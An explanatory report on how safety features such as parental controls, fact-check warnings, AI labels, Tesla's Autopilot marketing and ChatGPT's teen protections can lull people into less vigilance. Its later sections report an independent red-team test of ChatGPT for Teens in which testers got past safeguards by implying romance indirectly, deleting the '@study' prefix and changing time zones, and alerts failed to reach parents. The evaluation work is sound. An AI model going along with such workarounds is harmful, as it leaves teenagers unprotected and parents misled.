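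In Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026), two thirds of parents in Britain reported discussing online safety with their child every few months or more often, and 13% said they never had. The share who did so at least every few months was 80% among parents of children aged 10 to 12 and 62% among parents of those aged 16 and 17. When Ofcom asked 11- to 17-year-olds in late 2025 what they had done after seeing harmful content, only 15% said they had told an adult, and 47% said they had ignored it or scrolled past.

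Children expect to be more forthcoming than that. In the Australian survey, 92% of those whose parents regularly talked to them about online life thought they would tell a parent about something upsetting, compared with 79% of the rest. The two questions aren't equivalent, because plenty of harmful content doesn't upset the child who sees it. Still, parents who rely on a filter are probably wrong to assume that their child will mention everything it misses.

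Parental controls can reduce conversation even when parents stay vigilant, because children who resent the controls may tell their parents less. Of the Australian parents who used controls, 26% said they had caused distrust or conflict with their child, and the share was higher for teenagers (31%) than for younger children (21%).

The type of control may matter too. *Protection or punishment?* (2021), a study of parental control apps, argues that controls over whole categories of apps encourage slightly less parental involvement, because parents never have to look at what each app does. Having to approve each download encourages more involvement, at least until parents start approving everything without reading. In Australia, 46% of parents used download approval and 41% blocked particular sites, apps or content, so the two designs would be easy to compare.

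Following the same families over several years would control for stable differences between anxious and relaxed parents. Geurts, Vossen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Bidirectional Within-Family Effects of Restrictive Mediation Practices*, using three yearly surveys that began with 1,928 Dutch adolescents. However, they studied parents' rules and restrictions and children's problematic social media use, not whether installing a control changed how closely anyone watched. Even this design could not easily separate the effect of a filter from the effect of a frightening incident that made a parent install it and start checking messages in the same week.

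Random assignment would deal with that, but no published experiment seems to have randomly assigned parental controls to families and then measured supervision. Przybylski and Nash called for randomised trials of filters in both of their papers, and suggested recruiting households as they signed up for an internet service. They were interested in children's experiences, but the same trial could also test whether filters make parents less vigilant if it included a few extra questions, such as when the parent last looked at the child's screen.

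### Warnings on some headlines

Users may also become less vigilant themselves. Researchers have been able to test this with randomised experiments, because what people see on a screen is much easier to randomise than what parents install at home. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied the kind of warning that social media companies attach to stories disputed by fact-checkers. According to MIT News, they ran two online experiments with 6,739 Americans, who saw true and false headlines laid out as they would be on Facebook. The false headlines came from the fact-checking site Snopes.

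Putting warnings on some false headlines made people judge the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. Pennycook and colleagues explain that readers took a missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the story and found nothing wrong. Usually nobody had, because making up a false story is much easier than debunking one.

The readers' inference is reasonable. A reader might think that half of the headlines in her feed are false and that fact-checkers catch 40% of the false ones. Out of 100 headlines, she would expect 20 false ones with a warning, 30 false ones without, and 50 true ones. An untagged headline would then have a 62.5% chance of being true (50 out of 80), up from 50% without fact-checking, so she would be right to trust it more. But she would also put more trust in the 30 false headlines that the fact-checkers missed.

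Whether the warnings help her overall depends on whether she is right that fact-checkers catch 40% of false headlines. If she believes no headline with a warning, and believes the others in proportion to how likely she thinks they are to be true, then without warnings she would believe 25 of the 50 false headlines. With warnings on 20 of them, she believes about 19. But if the fact-checkers catch only 5%, warnings appear on two or three false headlines, and she still gives each of the other 47 or so a 62.5% chance of being true. She then believes about 30, more than she would without warnings. The correct figure for a headline without a warning would be about 51%, so almost all of her added trust is lulling in the strict sense, because it comes from overestimating the fact-checkers.

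Telling people how the warnings work doesn't seem to be enough to solve this. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that the implied truth effect persists even after the labelling policy is explained. Companies that advertise a filter may therefore not prevent misplaced trust by describing its limits on a help page, although a parent choosing a setting has more reason to read carefully than someone rating headlines for a small payment.

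"Verified" tags on true stories did work. When some stories carry warnings and others are marked as verified, readers can tell that a story with neither hasn't been checked. A company could similarly give parents a list of the kinds of conversation its filter examines and the kinds it doesn't.

These were survey experiments with American volunteers from an online marketplace, and people scrolling through a real feed may hardly notice which posts lack a warning. The result is therefore better evidence that people draw the inference than of how much harm it does on Facebook.

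### Labels on AI-made content

Labels that identify AI-generated text and images raise a similar problem. They also raise another because, unlike a fact-checker's warning, they indicate how content was made, not whether it is true. Even perfect AI labelling would miss a genuine photograph of a flood ten years ago that was misleadingly posted as yesterday's.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested how labelling AI-generated images affects whether people believe posts. An earlier experiment had used only misleading AI-generated images, so it could not show how labels affect other posts. This study also included harmless posts with AI images and false claims with human-made ones. According to the summary in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels made people less inclined to believe false claims illustrated with AI images, as intended. But they also made people more inclined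 to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and less inclined to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

The side effect could outweigh the benefit if most misinformation uses ordinary photographs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 false posts use AI images and 70 use real photographs, and that readers would believe half of each group without labels. If labels reduce belief in the 30 from 50% to 30%, readers believe six fewer false posts. If the missing label raises belief in the other 70 from 50% to 60%, they believe seven more. The labels would then have worked on the posts they covered and still left people deceived more often. Any true posts that readers rejected because of the labels would add to the harm.

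This is spillover, as in Viscusi's account of the medicine cabinet. Readers apply a general suspicion to every post, and when they think labels will identify the fakes, they become less suspicious even of posts the labels were never meant to cover. A teenager who has seen a chatbot refuse some questions might likewise assume that the answers it does give have been vetted, though these experiments involved headlines and images, not chatbots.

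Most other experiments on AI labels can't show whether this happens. They compare people who see a labelled item with people who see the same item unlabelled, and the second group doesn't know that labels exist, so they can't infer anything from a missing one. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, labelled as written by an AI model, labelled as written by a human expert, or unlabelled. The message was about equally persuasive in all three cases. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a representative sample of British adults and found that a label made an article seem less accurate but had little other effect.

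The labels may have had little effect in these experiments partly because participants had nothing to compare the labelled item with. In a study by Jakesch and colleagues, which the EEG paper describes, people read identical human-written Airbnb profiles. Being told that AI had written a profile lowered their trust in it only if they believed the profiles were a mix of AI and human writing. If that holds more widely, labels will affect people most in mixed feeds, where people are also most likely to trust an unlabelled post more than they should.

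Labels that warn of harm instead of identifying AI may avoid some of this. *Unspectacular Feed* reports that both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but that labels saying only that AI had made something did little to reduce people's desire to engage with it. Warnings about harm, alone or combined with AI labels, were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation. They could also cover the old flood photograph. But somebody has to judge each post before it can carry such a warning, so, as with fact-checking, most posts would never be reviewed.

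The "Verified" tag would not transfer easily either. A company could certify that a picture came from a camera, and readers might trust the picture more, but the certificate would be just as accurate for the photo of the ten-year-old flood.

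## Driver assistance sold under the name Autopilot

Researchers have studied both the marketing of partly self-driving cars, which are an AI product, and how closely their users pay attention. These cars can stay in their lane and adjust their speed to the traffic ahead for long stretches without help. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, on a scale from 0 to 5. The driver must still watch the road, because the system can't deal with many ordinary hazards. For example, the 2018 version of Cadillac's Super Cruise could not change lanes or swerve around obstacles, and it could return steering to the driver without advance notice. Partial automation differs from better brakes or seat belts, which might tempt people to drive faster, because it takes over the task that kept drivers alert.

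### What people infer from a name

In 2017 the US National Transportation Safety Board cited overreliance on Tesla's system, Autopilot, as a factor in a fatal crash. One board member worried that the name might lead drivers to think they needn't pay attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, tested this idea in a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers (Teoh 2020, *What's in a name*). Interviewers gave each driver two of five product names, chosen at random, and asked whether various activities would be safe while each system was running. They did not mention the brands or explain what the systems did.

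IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot". That compares with 33% for Nissan's ProPilot Assist, 27% for Super Cruise (InsideEVs) and 21% for Traffic Jam Assist (Car Throttle). More respondents also thought every other activity, including texting and reading a book, would be safe with "Autopilot" than with any other system name. Six percent thought they could safely take a nap, compared with 3% for the other names.

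About 800 people judged each name, so chance can't explain a gap of 15 points. The answers also didn't match what the systems could do. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that didn't warn drivers for taking their hands off the wheel, yet far more people thought doing so was safe with Autopilot than with Super Cruise. But many respondents probably knew that Autopilot was Tesla's, so their answers may reflect years of publicity as well as the name itself.

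Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent the views of Tesla owners. The objection is reasonable, since owners can read the manual and learn from driving the car. Still, in a later IIHS survey described by CBT News, many regular users of partial automation reported treating their cars as self-driving. About 40% of those with Autopilot or Super Cruise said the system had at some point locked them out for not paying attention. The survey doesn't show whether the name or long experience made these drivers so confident.

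### One car under two names

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) tested the effect of marketing by describing the same car in two ways. They taught 90 drivers to use Super Cruise in a Cadillac with its badges covered. Half the drivers received materials that called the system "AutonoDrive" and stressed its capabilities. One picture in these materials showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, and the video's narrator read the limitations quickly in a flat voice. The other half received materials that called the system "DriveAssist" and stressed its limitations and the driver's responsibility. Both versions contained the same essential safety information and nothing false.

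Of the 90 drivers, 88 correctly answered that they had to keep paying attention to the road. But the AutonoDrive group had more confidence in the system in all eight collision scenarios the researchers described, such as a car in the next lane moving into theirs. Drivers in that group were more likely to believe, wrongly, that the system would respond to vehicles beside or behind their car. They were also more willing to eat, hold a phone conversation or drive faster than usual with it on.

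Everyone then drove about 31 miles on a motorway. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020) reports that AutonoDrive drivers kept their hands and feet away from the controls more of the time. When the system unexpectedly gave back control, they were more likely to take at least five seconds to respond. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels about 130 metres in that time.

This is lulling in the strict sense, because the researchers could compare what people believed with what the car could do. A ban on false statements would not have prevented it, since every statement in the AutonoDrive materials was true. The experiment doesn't show how much the name alone mattered, because the pictures, emphasis and tone changed with it. A researcher also sat beside each driver, which probably made both groups more careful than they would be alone.

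Singer and Jenness also describe a German simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues, who gave people introductions to the automated system that either raised or lowered their trust in it. Those with raised trust looked away from the road for longer, took over more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash. But the simulated car was Level 3, which lets drivers look away until it alerts them to take over, so the system permitted some of this looking away.

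### What drivers learn from a system that seldom fails

Driving the car also changed what people believed. Singer and Jenness had given the DriveAssist group the version that stressed limitations. Before the drive, 27% of this group wrongly thought the system would slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high. After about 35 minutes on the road, 62% thought so. Probably nothing on the motorway had contradicted this belief.

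Experience can also correct a false belief, though it seems to correct only the mistakes that drivers encounter on the road. Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people an accurate, an incomplete or an incorrect description of adaptive cruise control, a simpler system that controls only speed. Over three simulator drives, the groups' beliefs became more accurate, and those who had read an overstated description ended up trusting the system least. In a follow-up on real roads, 15 people drove the same route ten times over two months. They tended to forget limitations they had heard about in training but never encountered.

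The most dangerous mistakes may be too rare for most drivers to encounter. Suppose a system makes one at random every 10,000 miles on average, and a driver uses it for 650 miles a month. That driver has about a 94% chance of encountering none in the first month and a 46% chance of encountering none in a year. Yet 100,000 such drivers would together encounter about 6,500 a month.

Correcting the advertising would remove only the false confidence that the advertising created. If the company advertised the exact failure rate instead, a driver would start with a more accurate idea of the risk, but each uneventful trip would still make watching seem like a waste of effort. She might stop watching without believing anything false, because supervising a machine that almost never needs help is dull.

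Studies on real roads suggest that this kind of drift happens, although the evidence is weaker than the headlines imply. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent Boston-area drivers Volvos with a system called Pilot Assist for four weeks. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that people were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the beginning. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) then extended the trial to 29 drivers in three groups. The table shows the share of time each group spent on distractions that occupied their eyes and hands, such as phones, food and grooming.

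| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

At first, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but their distraction then more than tripled. They used the system so little that the figures for the later weeks come from about an hour of driving in group A and 36 minutes in group B. Group A's increase wasn't statistically significant. Most of that group's data had also appeared in the earlier trial, so the two reports aren't independent evidence.

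Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. Its training had emphasised the system's benefits, while groups A and B had heard more about its limitations. The difference may be another effect of marketing, but Volvo had also updated the software by then, and the researchers had changed how they recruited drivers. Drivers in group C also averaged about two hours each with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight, against 10 to 15 minutes in the other groups, so they may have got used to it sooner.

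Not every study shows drivers relaxing. Reagan and colleagues cite work by McDonnell and others in which drivers, after six weeks to get used to partial automation, had a higher mental workload with the system on than when they drove manually. Some of them may have been working hard to supervise it.

### Making drivers pay attention

As a safeguard, most cars with partial automation check for hands on the wheel or use a camera to check where the driver is looking, and they alert drivers who seem to have stopped paying attention. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 people new to Autopilot responded to its alerts over a month in a Tesla Model 3. The first alert was a silent message to "apply slight turning force to steering wheel". If they did nothing, the car beeped, then slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

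Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 alerts, 98% of which stopped at the silent stage. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of silent-only alerts rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of alerts that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Around the silent alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and drivers spent more time looking off the road and doing other things. They had learned how long they could ignore the alerts and how to clear them quickly. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that people trained to think attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do exactly that.

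Drivers learned from the alerts to move the wheel, which is only a rough sign of attention. In about half of the silent alerts with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the alert began, because the sensor could detect a push but not a resting hand. Some drivers cleared alerts with a knee.

Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, but one driver had 12 of the 16, so the fall is weak evidence that a stiff penalty works on other drivers. Nobody drove without alerts for comparison, and drivers might have become even less attentive without them. The cars ran software from 2021 and 2022, when Autopilot's monitoring did not use their driver-facing cameras, and newer versions may perform differently.

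A camera that tracks the driver's gaze measures attention more closely than a sensor in the steering wheel, but a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. The car news site Motor1 reports that IIHS gave nearly all of 14 carmakers poor ratings for driver monitoring.

Another approach is to give drivers something to do. Some systems stay on when the driver makes small steering adjustments. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of such cars were 40 to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in difficult situations. Most owners thought their cars worked this way, whether or not they did, so few can have chosen a car for this feature. But the study measured stated intentions, and different brands may attract different drivers.

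The same problem could arise if a chatbot company sent parents a weekly reminder to check on their child. A father might get used to tapping "reviewed" without reading anything, and the company's records would wrongly suggest that he was paying attention.

### California's case against Tesla

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, filed complaints alleging that Tesla's claims about Autopilot and a more advanced package, Full Self-Driving, implied that the cars could drive themselves (California Insider, *California Allows Tesla to Continue Sales in State for Now*). After a five-day hearing in 2025, an administrative law judge concluded that calling the driver-assistance features "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. The judge described the name as part of a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers",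 Electrek (2026) reports, and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days.

Tesla argued that the US Constitution protected its advertising as free speech. It also said the DMV had taken its statements out of context and ignored its warnings, according to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*. Tesla did warn drivers. IIHS, despite criticising the name, agrees that Tesla's manual clearly calls Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature", and the car's screen prompted drivers when they needed to put a hand on the wheel.

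But a clear warning may not be enough. Almost everyone in Singer and Jenness's experiment understood that they had to watch the road, yet the AutonoDrive group was still less careful. People can know a rule and still think it matters less because the product sounds capable.

Tesla also said that "not one single customer" had reported a problem. But drivers who are overconfident because of the name have no reason to complain until something goes wrong, and even then they may not blame the name. The test for deceptive advertising in American law is generally whether a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers, so a regulator doesn't need a complaint to prove its case.

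Tesla also replies to its critics that Autopilot reduces crashes. It publishes figures in which cars using Autopilot travel further between crashes than other cars. People use such systems mainly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile anyway, so a raw comparison makes the system look safer than it is. Reagan and colleagues consider it unclear whether drivers are safer with partial automation. Even if they are, the name could still mislead them and reduce the benefit.

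The break-even model from earlier shows why the benefit is uncertain. Attentive drivers are very good at avoiding crashes, so even a small loss of vigilance can do a lot of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attentive driver avoids harm in 99 of 100 dangerous situations. A system that handles 90 of them alone leaves ten for the driver. If inattention reduces her success rate in those to 85%, harm rises from 1 situation in 100 to 1.5. The system would have to handle more than 93 of the 100 to leave her better off.

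In December 2025 the California DMV accepted the judge's findings but softened the penalties. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). Tesla could either stop using the name for its driver-assistance software or confirm that its cars could operate without a human actively monitoring them (Insurance Journal, *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold*, 2025).

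Tesla stopped using the term "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that the company had avoided the suspension. The change came more than three years after the first complaints. It may give new buyers more realistic expectations, but people who had used Autopilot for years had already formed their habits.

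Customers who sued Tesla together had less success. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian customers bring class actions over the company's self-driving claims. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the reason was that nobody had proved that all the customers saw the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. Safety claims scattered across web pages and interviews may be hard to challenge in a class action, but buyers are much more likely to have all seen a product's name.

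### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement.

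The marketing was part of the case. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that Tesla's choice of the word "Autopilot" showed it was willing to mislead people, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Jurors also heard public claims about the system by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Tesla complained that this was unfair, Electrek reports. According to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*, Tesla maintained that McGee's negligence, not the car's design, caused the crash.

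Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla then appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, asked the court to reverse the punitive award, arguing that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible. The appeal was still pending that summer.

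The verdict is weaker evidence about advertising than it may seem, because the jury also considered how Tesla had designed the car. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, objects that the verdict would oblige carmakers to add "non-standard automotive features". A jury can also find a company partly responsible for a crash without deciding how much its claims contributed to the driver's inattention. McGee might have reached for his phone because of Tesla's claims or because he had got used to Autopilot. He might also have done it in a car with no automation.

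## ChatGPT's parental controls and ChatGPT for Teens

Parents usually can't see their teenager's conversations with ChatGPT, whereas a driver using Autopilot can look up at the road at any time. OpenAI's parental controls don't show parents the conversations, but they let parents change some settings, and OpenAI says it will contact them if a conversation suggests serious danger. Parents who trust the company to do this have a reason to stop asking their teenager about ChatGPT, so it matters how well the alerts work.

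### What OpenAI launched

OpenAI released its parental controls on 29 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent and teenager link their accounts when one accepts the other's invitation. The parent can then set quiet hours when ChatGPT won't work, and turn off voice mode, memory, image generation and the use of the teenager's chats to train models. Linking also limits graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and only the parent can switch these limits off.

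The alerts come closest to replacing supervision. Software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it finds. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. OpenAI expected some false alarms but thought it better to alert parents than to "stay silent". It also warned that its guardrails were "not foolproof" and advised parents to talk to their teenagers about using AI. In July 2026 OpenAI also began alerting parents when it closed a linked teenager's account over violent threats or acts.

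Protections for teenagers work only if OpenAI knows which users are teenagers. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that the company began using in January 2026 to estimate whether a user is under 18. The estimate is based on the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, what time of day the person is active and how they use ChatGPT over time. If the model estimates that someone is under 18, ChatGPT limits sensitive content. An adult wrongly classified as under 18 can prove their age by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking service. OpenAI wrote that when it isn't confident about someone's age, "we default to a safer experience". It did not publish an error rate with the announcement.

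ChatGPT for Teens followed on 18 August 2026. It is a collection of settings that ChatGPT turns on for any account that OpenAI knows or suspects belongs to someone aged 13 to 17. It added reminders to take breaks, tools to steer teenagers away from copying homework answers, and rules against ChatGPT using romantic language or implying that it has feelings. OpenAI advertised "Stronger protections, on by default" and announced that alerts would also cover eating disorders. The Journal reported that the company aimed to "make sure that this is safe, even if you don't use parental controls".

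The alerts, however, require parental controls. A parent who reads about the launch but never links accounts with their teen will not get an alert, whatever the teen types.

OpenAI is more guarded on its help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. It says alerts "are not real-time monitoring" and "may not identify every concern". The alerts describe the type of danger but never include the conversation, and alerts about disordered eating don't cover ChatGPT's separate Work and Codex tools. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink their accounts at any time, although OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, OpenAI also says it can't guarantee that every response will be appropriate.

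These statements are accurate, and a parent who read them all would have a fair idea of what the alerts can do. But the drivers who learned about "AutonoDrive" were also given an accurate description of its limitations, and they still trusted the car too much. Parents are also more likely to see the launch announcement than a help page.

### The October 2026 assessment

The Youth AI Safety Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families on media and technology. On 7 October 2026, it rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. According to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August, before the new mode launched, and the rest between 25 August and 28 September.

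Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, and it generally gave no instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. It had also refused the roleplay before the launch, when teenagers' accounts already had some protections, so those refusals are little evidence of what the new mode added. The tester could also avoid the refusals more easily by not stating the romance openly. When the tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", ChatGPT answered as the tester's partner.

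The institute also tested how ChatGPT responded to teenagers in distress. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the institute's 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional or general medical help. Testers sent these prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the launch.

| Responses to the 201 prompts that | Before launch | After launch |
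|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT missed slightly more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch. It had missed almost as many before, and the difference of three percentage points, or about six prompts, could easily be chance. Hotline referrals fell by more, about 20 prompts. The drop was especially steep for depression, where the share of responses naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. For suicide and self-harm, that share fell from 88% to 77%, but the share giving any resource stayed at 88%. For substance use, the share naming a hotline rose from 4% to 58%.

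Parents may care most about the last row of the table, which improved. A teenager who tells her mother what she has told ChatGPT no longer depends on an alert. But the responses also became less urgent and harder to read, going from about an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level. Most no longer included a question such as whether the teenager was safe right now.

None of these changes can be confidently attributed to the teen mode. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, and it did not check how closely its scorers agreed. OpenAI also disputes the trend. Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reports that the company's own, larger data showed more hotline information appearing to under-18s during the period. Both sides could be right, because the total number of appearances can rise simply when more teenagers use ChatGPT or more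 of them are in distress. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish the share of conversations needing a hotline in which one appeared.

Several disputes concern what parents would expect from a feature's name. A parent can schedule Study Hours, during which ChatGPT is supposed to guide a teenager through homework instead of doing it. The feature puts "@study" in front of each message. When testers deleted the prefix, ChatGPT completed every assignment. OpenAI told Fried that it had deliberately made Study Hours easy to leave, after consulting teenagers and education experts. The company accurately describes the setting on its help page as one that affects how new chats start. But a parent who has seen only the name "Study Hours" among the parental controls may still think that a teenager can't leave it.

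Quiet Hours is a real lock, though testers got round it by changing the time zone on the device.

### Teenagers with adult accounts

To test age prediction, the institute opened several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and used them as young teenagers might. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats. They wrote about puberty, middle-school homework and needing their parents to drive them places, and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged the age but never switched to the teen version.

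Fried reports that OpenAI says the system deliberately waits for several signals and can take up to two weeks, and that users get some extra protection until then, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens. If so, a seven-day test was too short to show that these accounts would never have switched. It does show that a 13-year-old who lies about her age at sign-up can go at least a week without the teen version. The institute also saw no sign of the interim protection.

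A parent might not expect that delay. OpenAI wrote at launch that users who "state their age is between 13 and 17" are automatically placed in the teen version. It presumably meant the age given at registration, but a parent could easily think it also covers an age typed into a chat. A father who sees ChatGPT respond to his daughter as if she were 13 may conclude that the teen version is on, a mistake the institute warns about.

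Age prediction also matters for the institute's main demand, that OpenAI stop marketing the product and keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the safeguards work. A ban that relied on users' stated ages would lead some teenagers to register as adults, and adult accounts have fewer protections and no parental alerts. The institute proposes treating anyone who hasn't proved they are an adult as a minor. That would stop teenagers from getting adult accounts just by giving a false age, but it would also require a very large number of adults to prove their age to use a chatbot.

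### Alerts that did not arrive

The institute's most worrying result comes from a separate test of the alerts, in which none of the parent accounts received one. Testers created more than a dozen free accounts with teenage ages, linked each to a parent account, and played four invented teenagers. Amara, 14, is suicidal; Priya, 13, is harming herself; and Vivian, 17, and Elise, 16, have eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and in all of them the teenager explicitly disclosed the danger.

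The accounts that testers used for the main set of prompts did trigger some alerts to parents. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from an account registered to a 13-year-old. The linked parent received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from a different account. The parent received one alert about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour.

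The institute inferred from this contrast that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a single conversation is. If that is right, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then mentions suicide for the first time may not trigger an alert.

However, the accounts with a long history had also been linked for longer, and the account behind the two later alerts was paid, while all the new accounts were free. The timing doesn't fit well either, because the institute dates its example of the suicide alert to 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began. That account can hardly have had weeks of history unless testers had used it earlier.

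OpenAI's explanation is that linking accounts takes time. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story, the company said that "the bulk of their testing may have begun and concluded before activation" of the controls was complete. A representative later said that OpenAI checks a parent's identity before finishing the link, to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult or someone dangerous, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). This can take several hours but is often much faster. The representative said OpenAI has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once the accounts are linked.

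The institute checked its records and found that it had linked some accounts for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its interpretation but hasn't published how many accounts were linked for more than three hours, and the strength of the result depends on that number. If 13 were, getting no alerts from them would make it unlikely that the system catches more than about a fifth of such conversations. If only three were, the system could plausibly catch as many as 63%.

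Some of the eating-disorder conversations may also have taken place too early to trigger an alert. OpenAI announced those alerts on 18 August but did not turn them on until 10 September. At least one conversation seems to have come after that, because the institute shows one from 17 September on a free, linked account registered to a 16-year-old, which fits Elise. Neither side appears to have published a retest, although testers could easily link 50 accounts, wait two days and repeat the conversations.

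Even if OpenAI's explanation is entirely correct, the delay is a problem for parents who link accounts because they are frightened and need alerts that same night. Some parents in the Australian survey first introduced rules or controls after something bad happened to their child online. OpenAI added the waiting period to its help page only after the institute's tests, so a parent who linked accounts in September could not have learned about it there. Similarly, for 23 days, a parent who had read the launch announcement might have been relying on an eating-disorder alert that did not yet exist.

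### Two alerts in 450 prompts

News coverage reported two alerts across 450 prompts, a figure that makes the system look worse than the evidence shows. Psychiatrists had judged that 251 of those prompts warranted a crisis resource, so the other 199 should be excluded. A message can also warrant a crisis resource without warranting an alert to a parent, and the institute did not count how many prompts warranted an alert. The prompts covered many mental-health conditions, while OpenAI had promised alerts only for self-harm, disordered eating and some cases of violence.

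The prompts also all came from one account. The parent received two alerts, and later conversations about suicide and disordered eating produced no more. That is the right number if OpenAI means to send one alert about each kind of danger, but far too few if parents should hear every time the danger recurs. OpenAI has not explained which it intends. When Engadget asked what kinds of conversation about eating disorders would trigger an alert, for its article *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, the company replied only that signs of possible "serious self-harm" could do so.

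The alerts that do arrive seem to be getting faster. Engadget reports that when Common Sense Media tested them in November 2025, they took from 24 hours to more than 48, and some never came. After the August launch, both alerts arrived within an hour, though two alerts are very little evidence. Their speed is also less useful because neither gave the time of the conversation, so a parent would not know whether it had happened the night before or ten minutes ago. The institute says that some mental-health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

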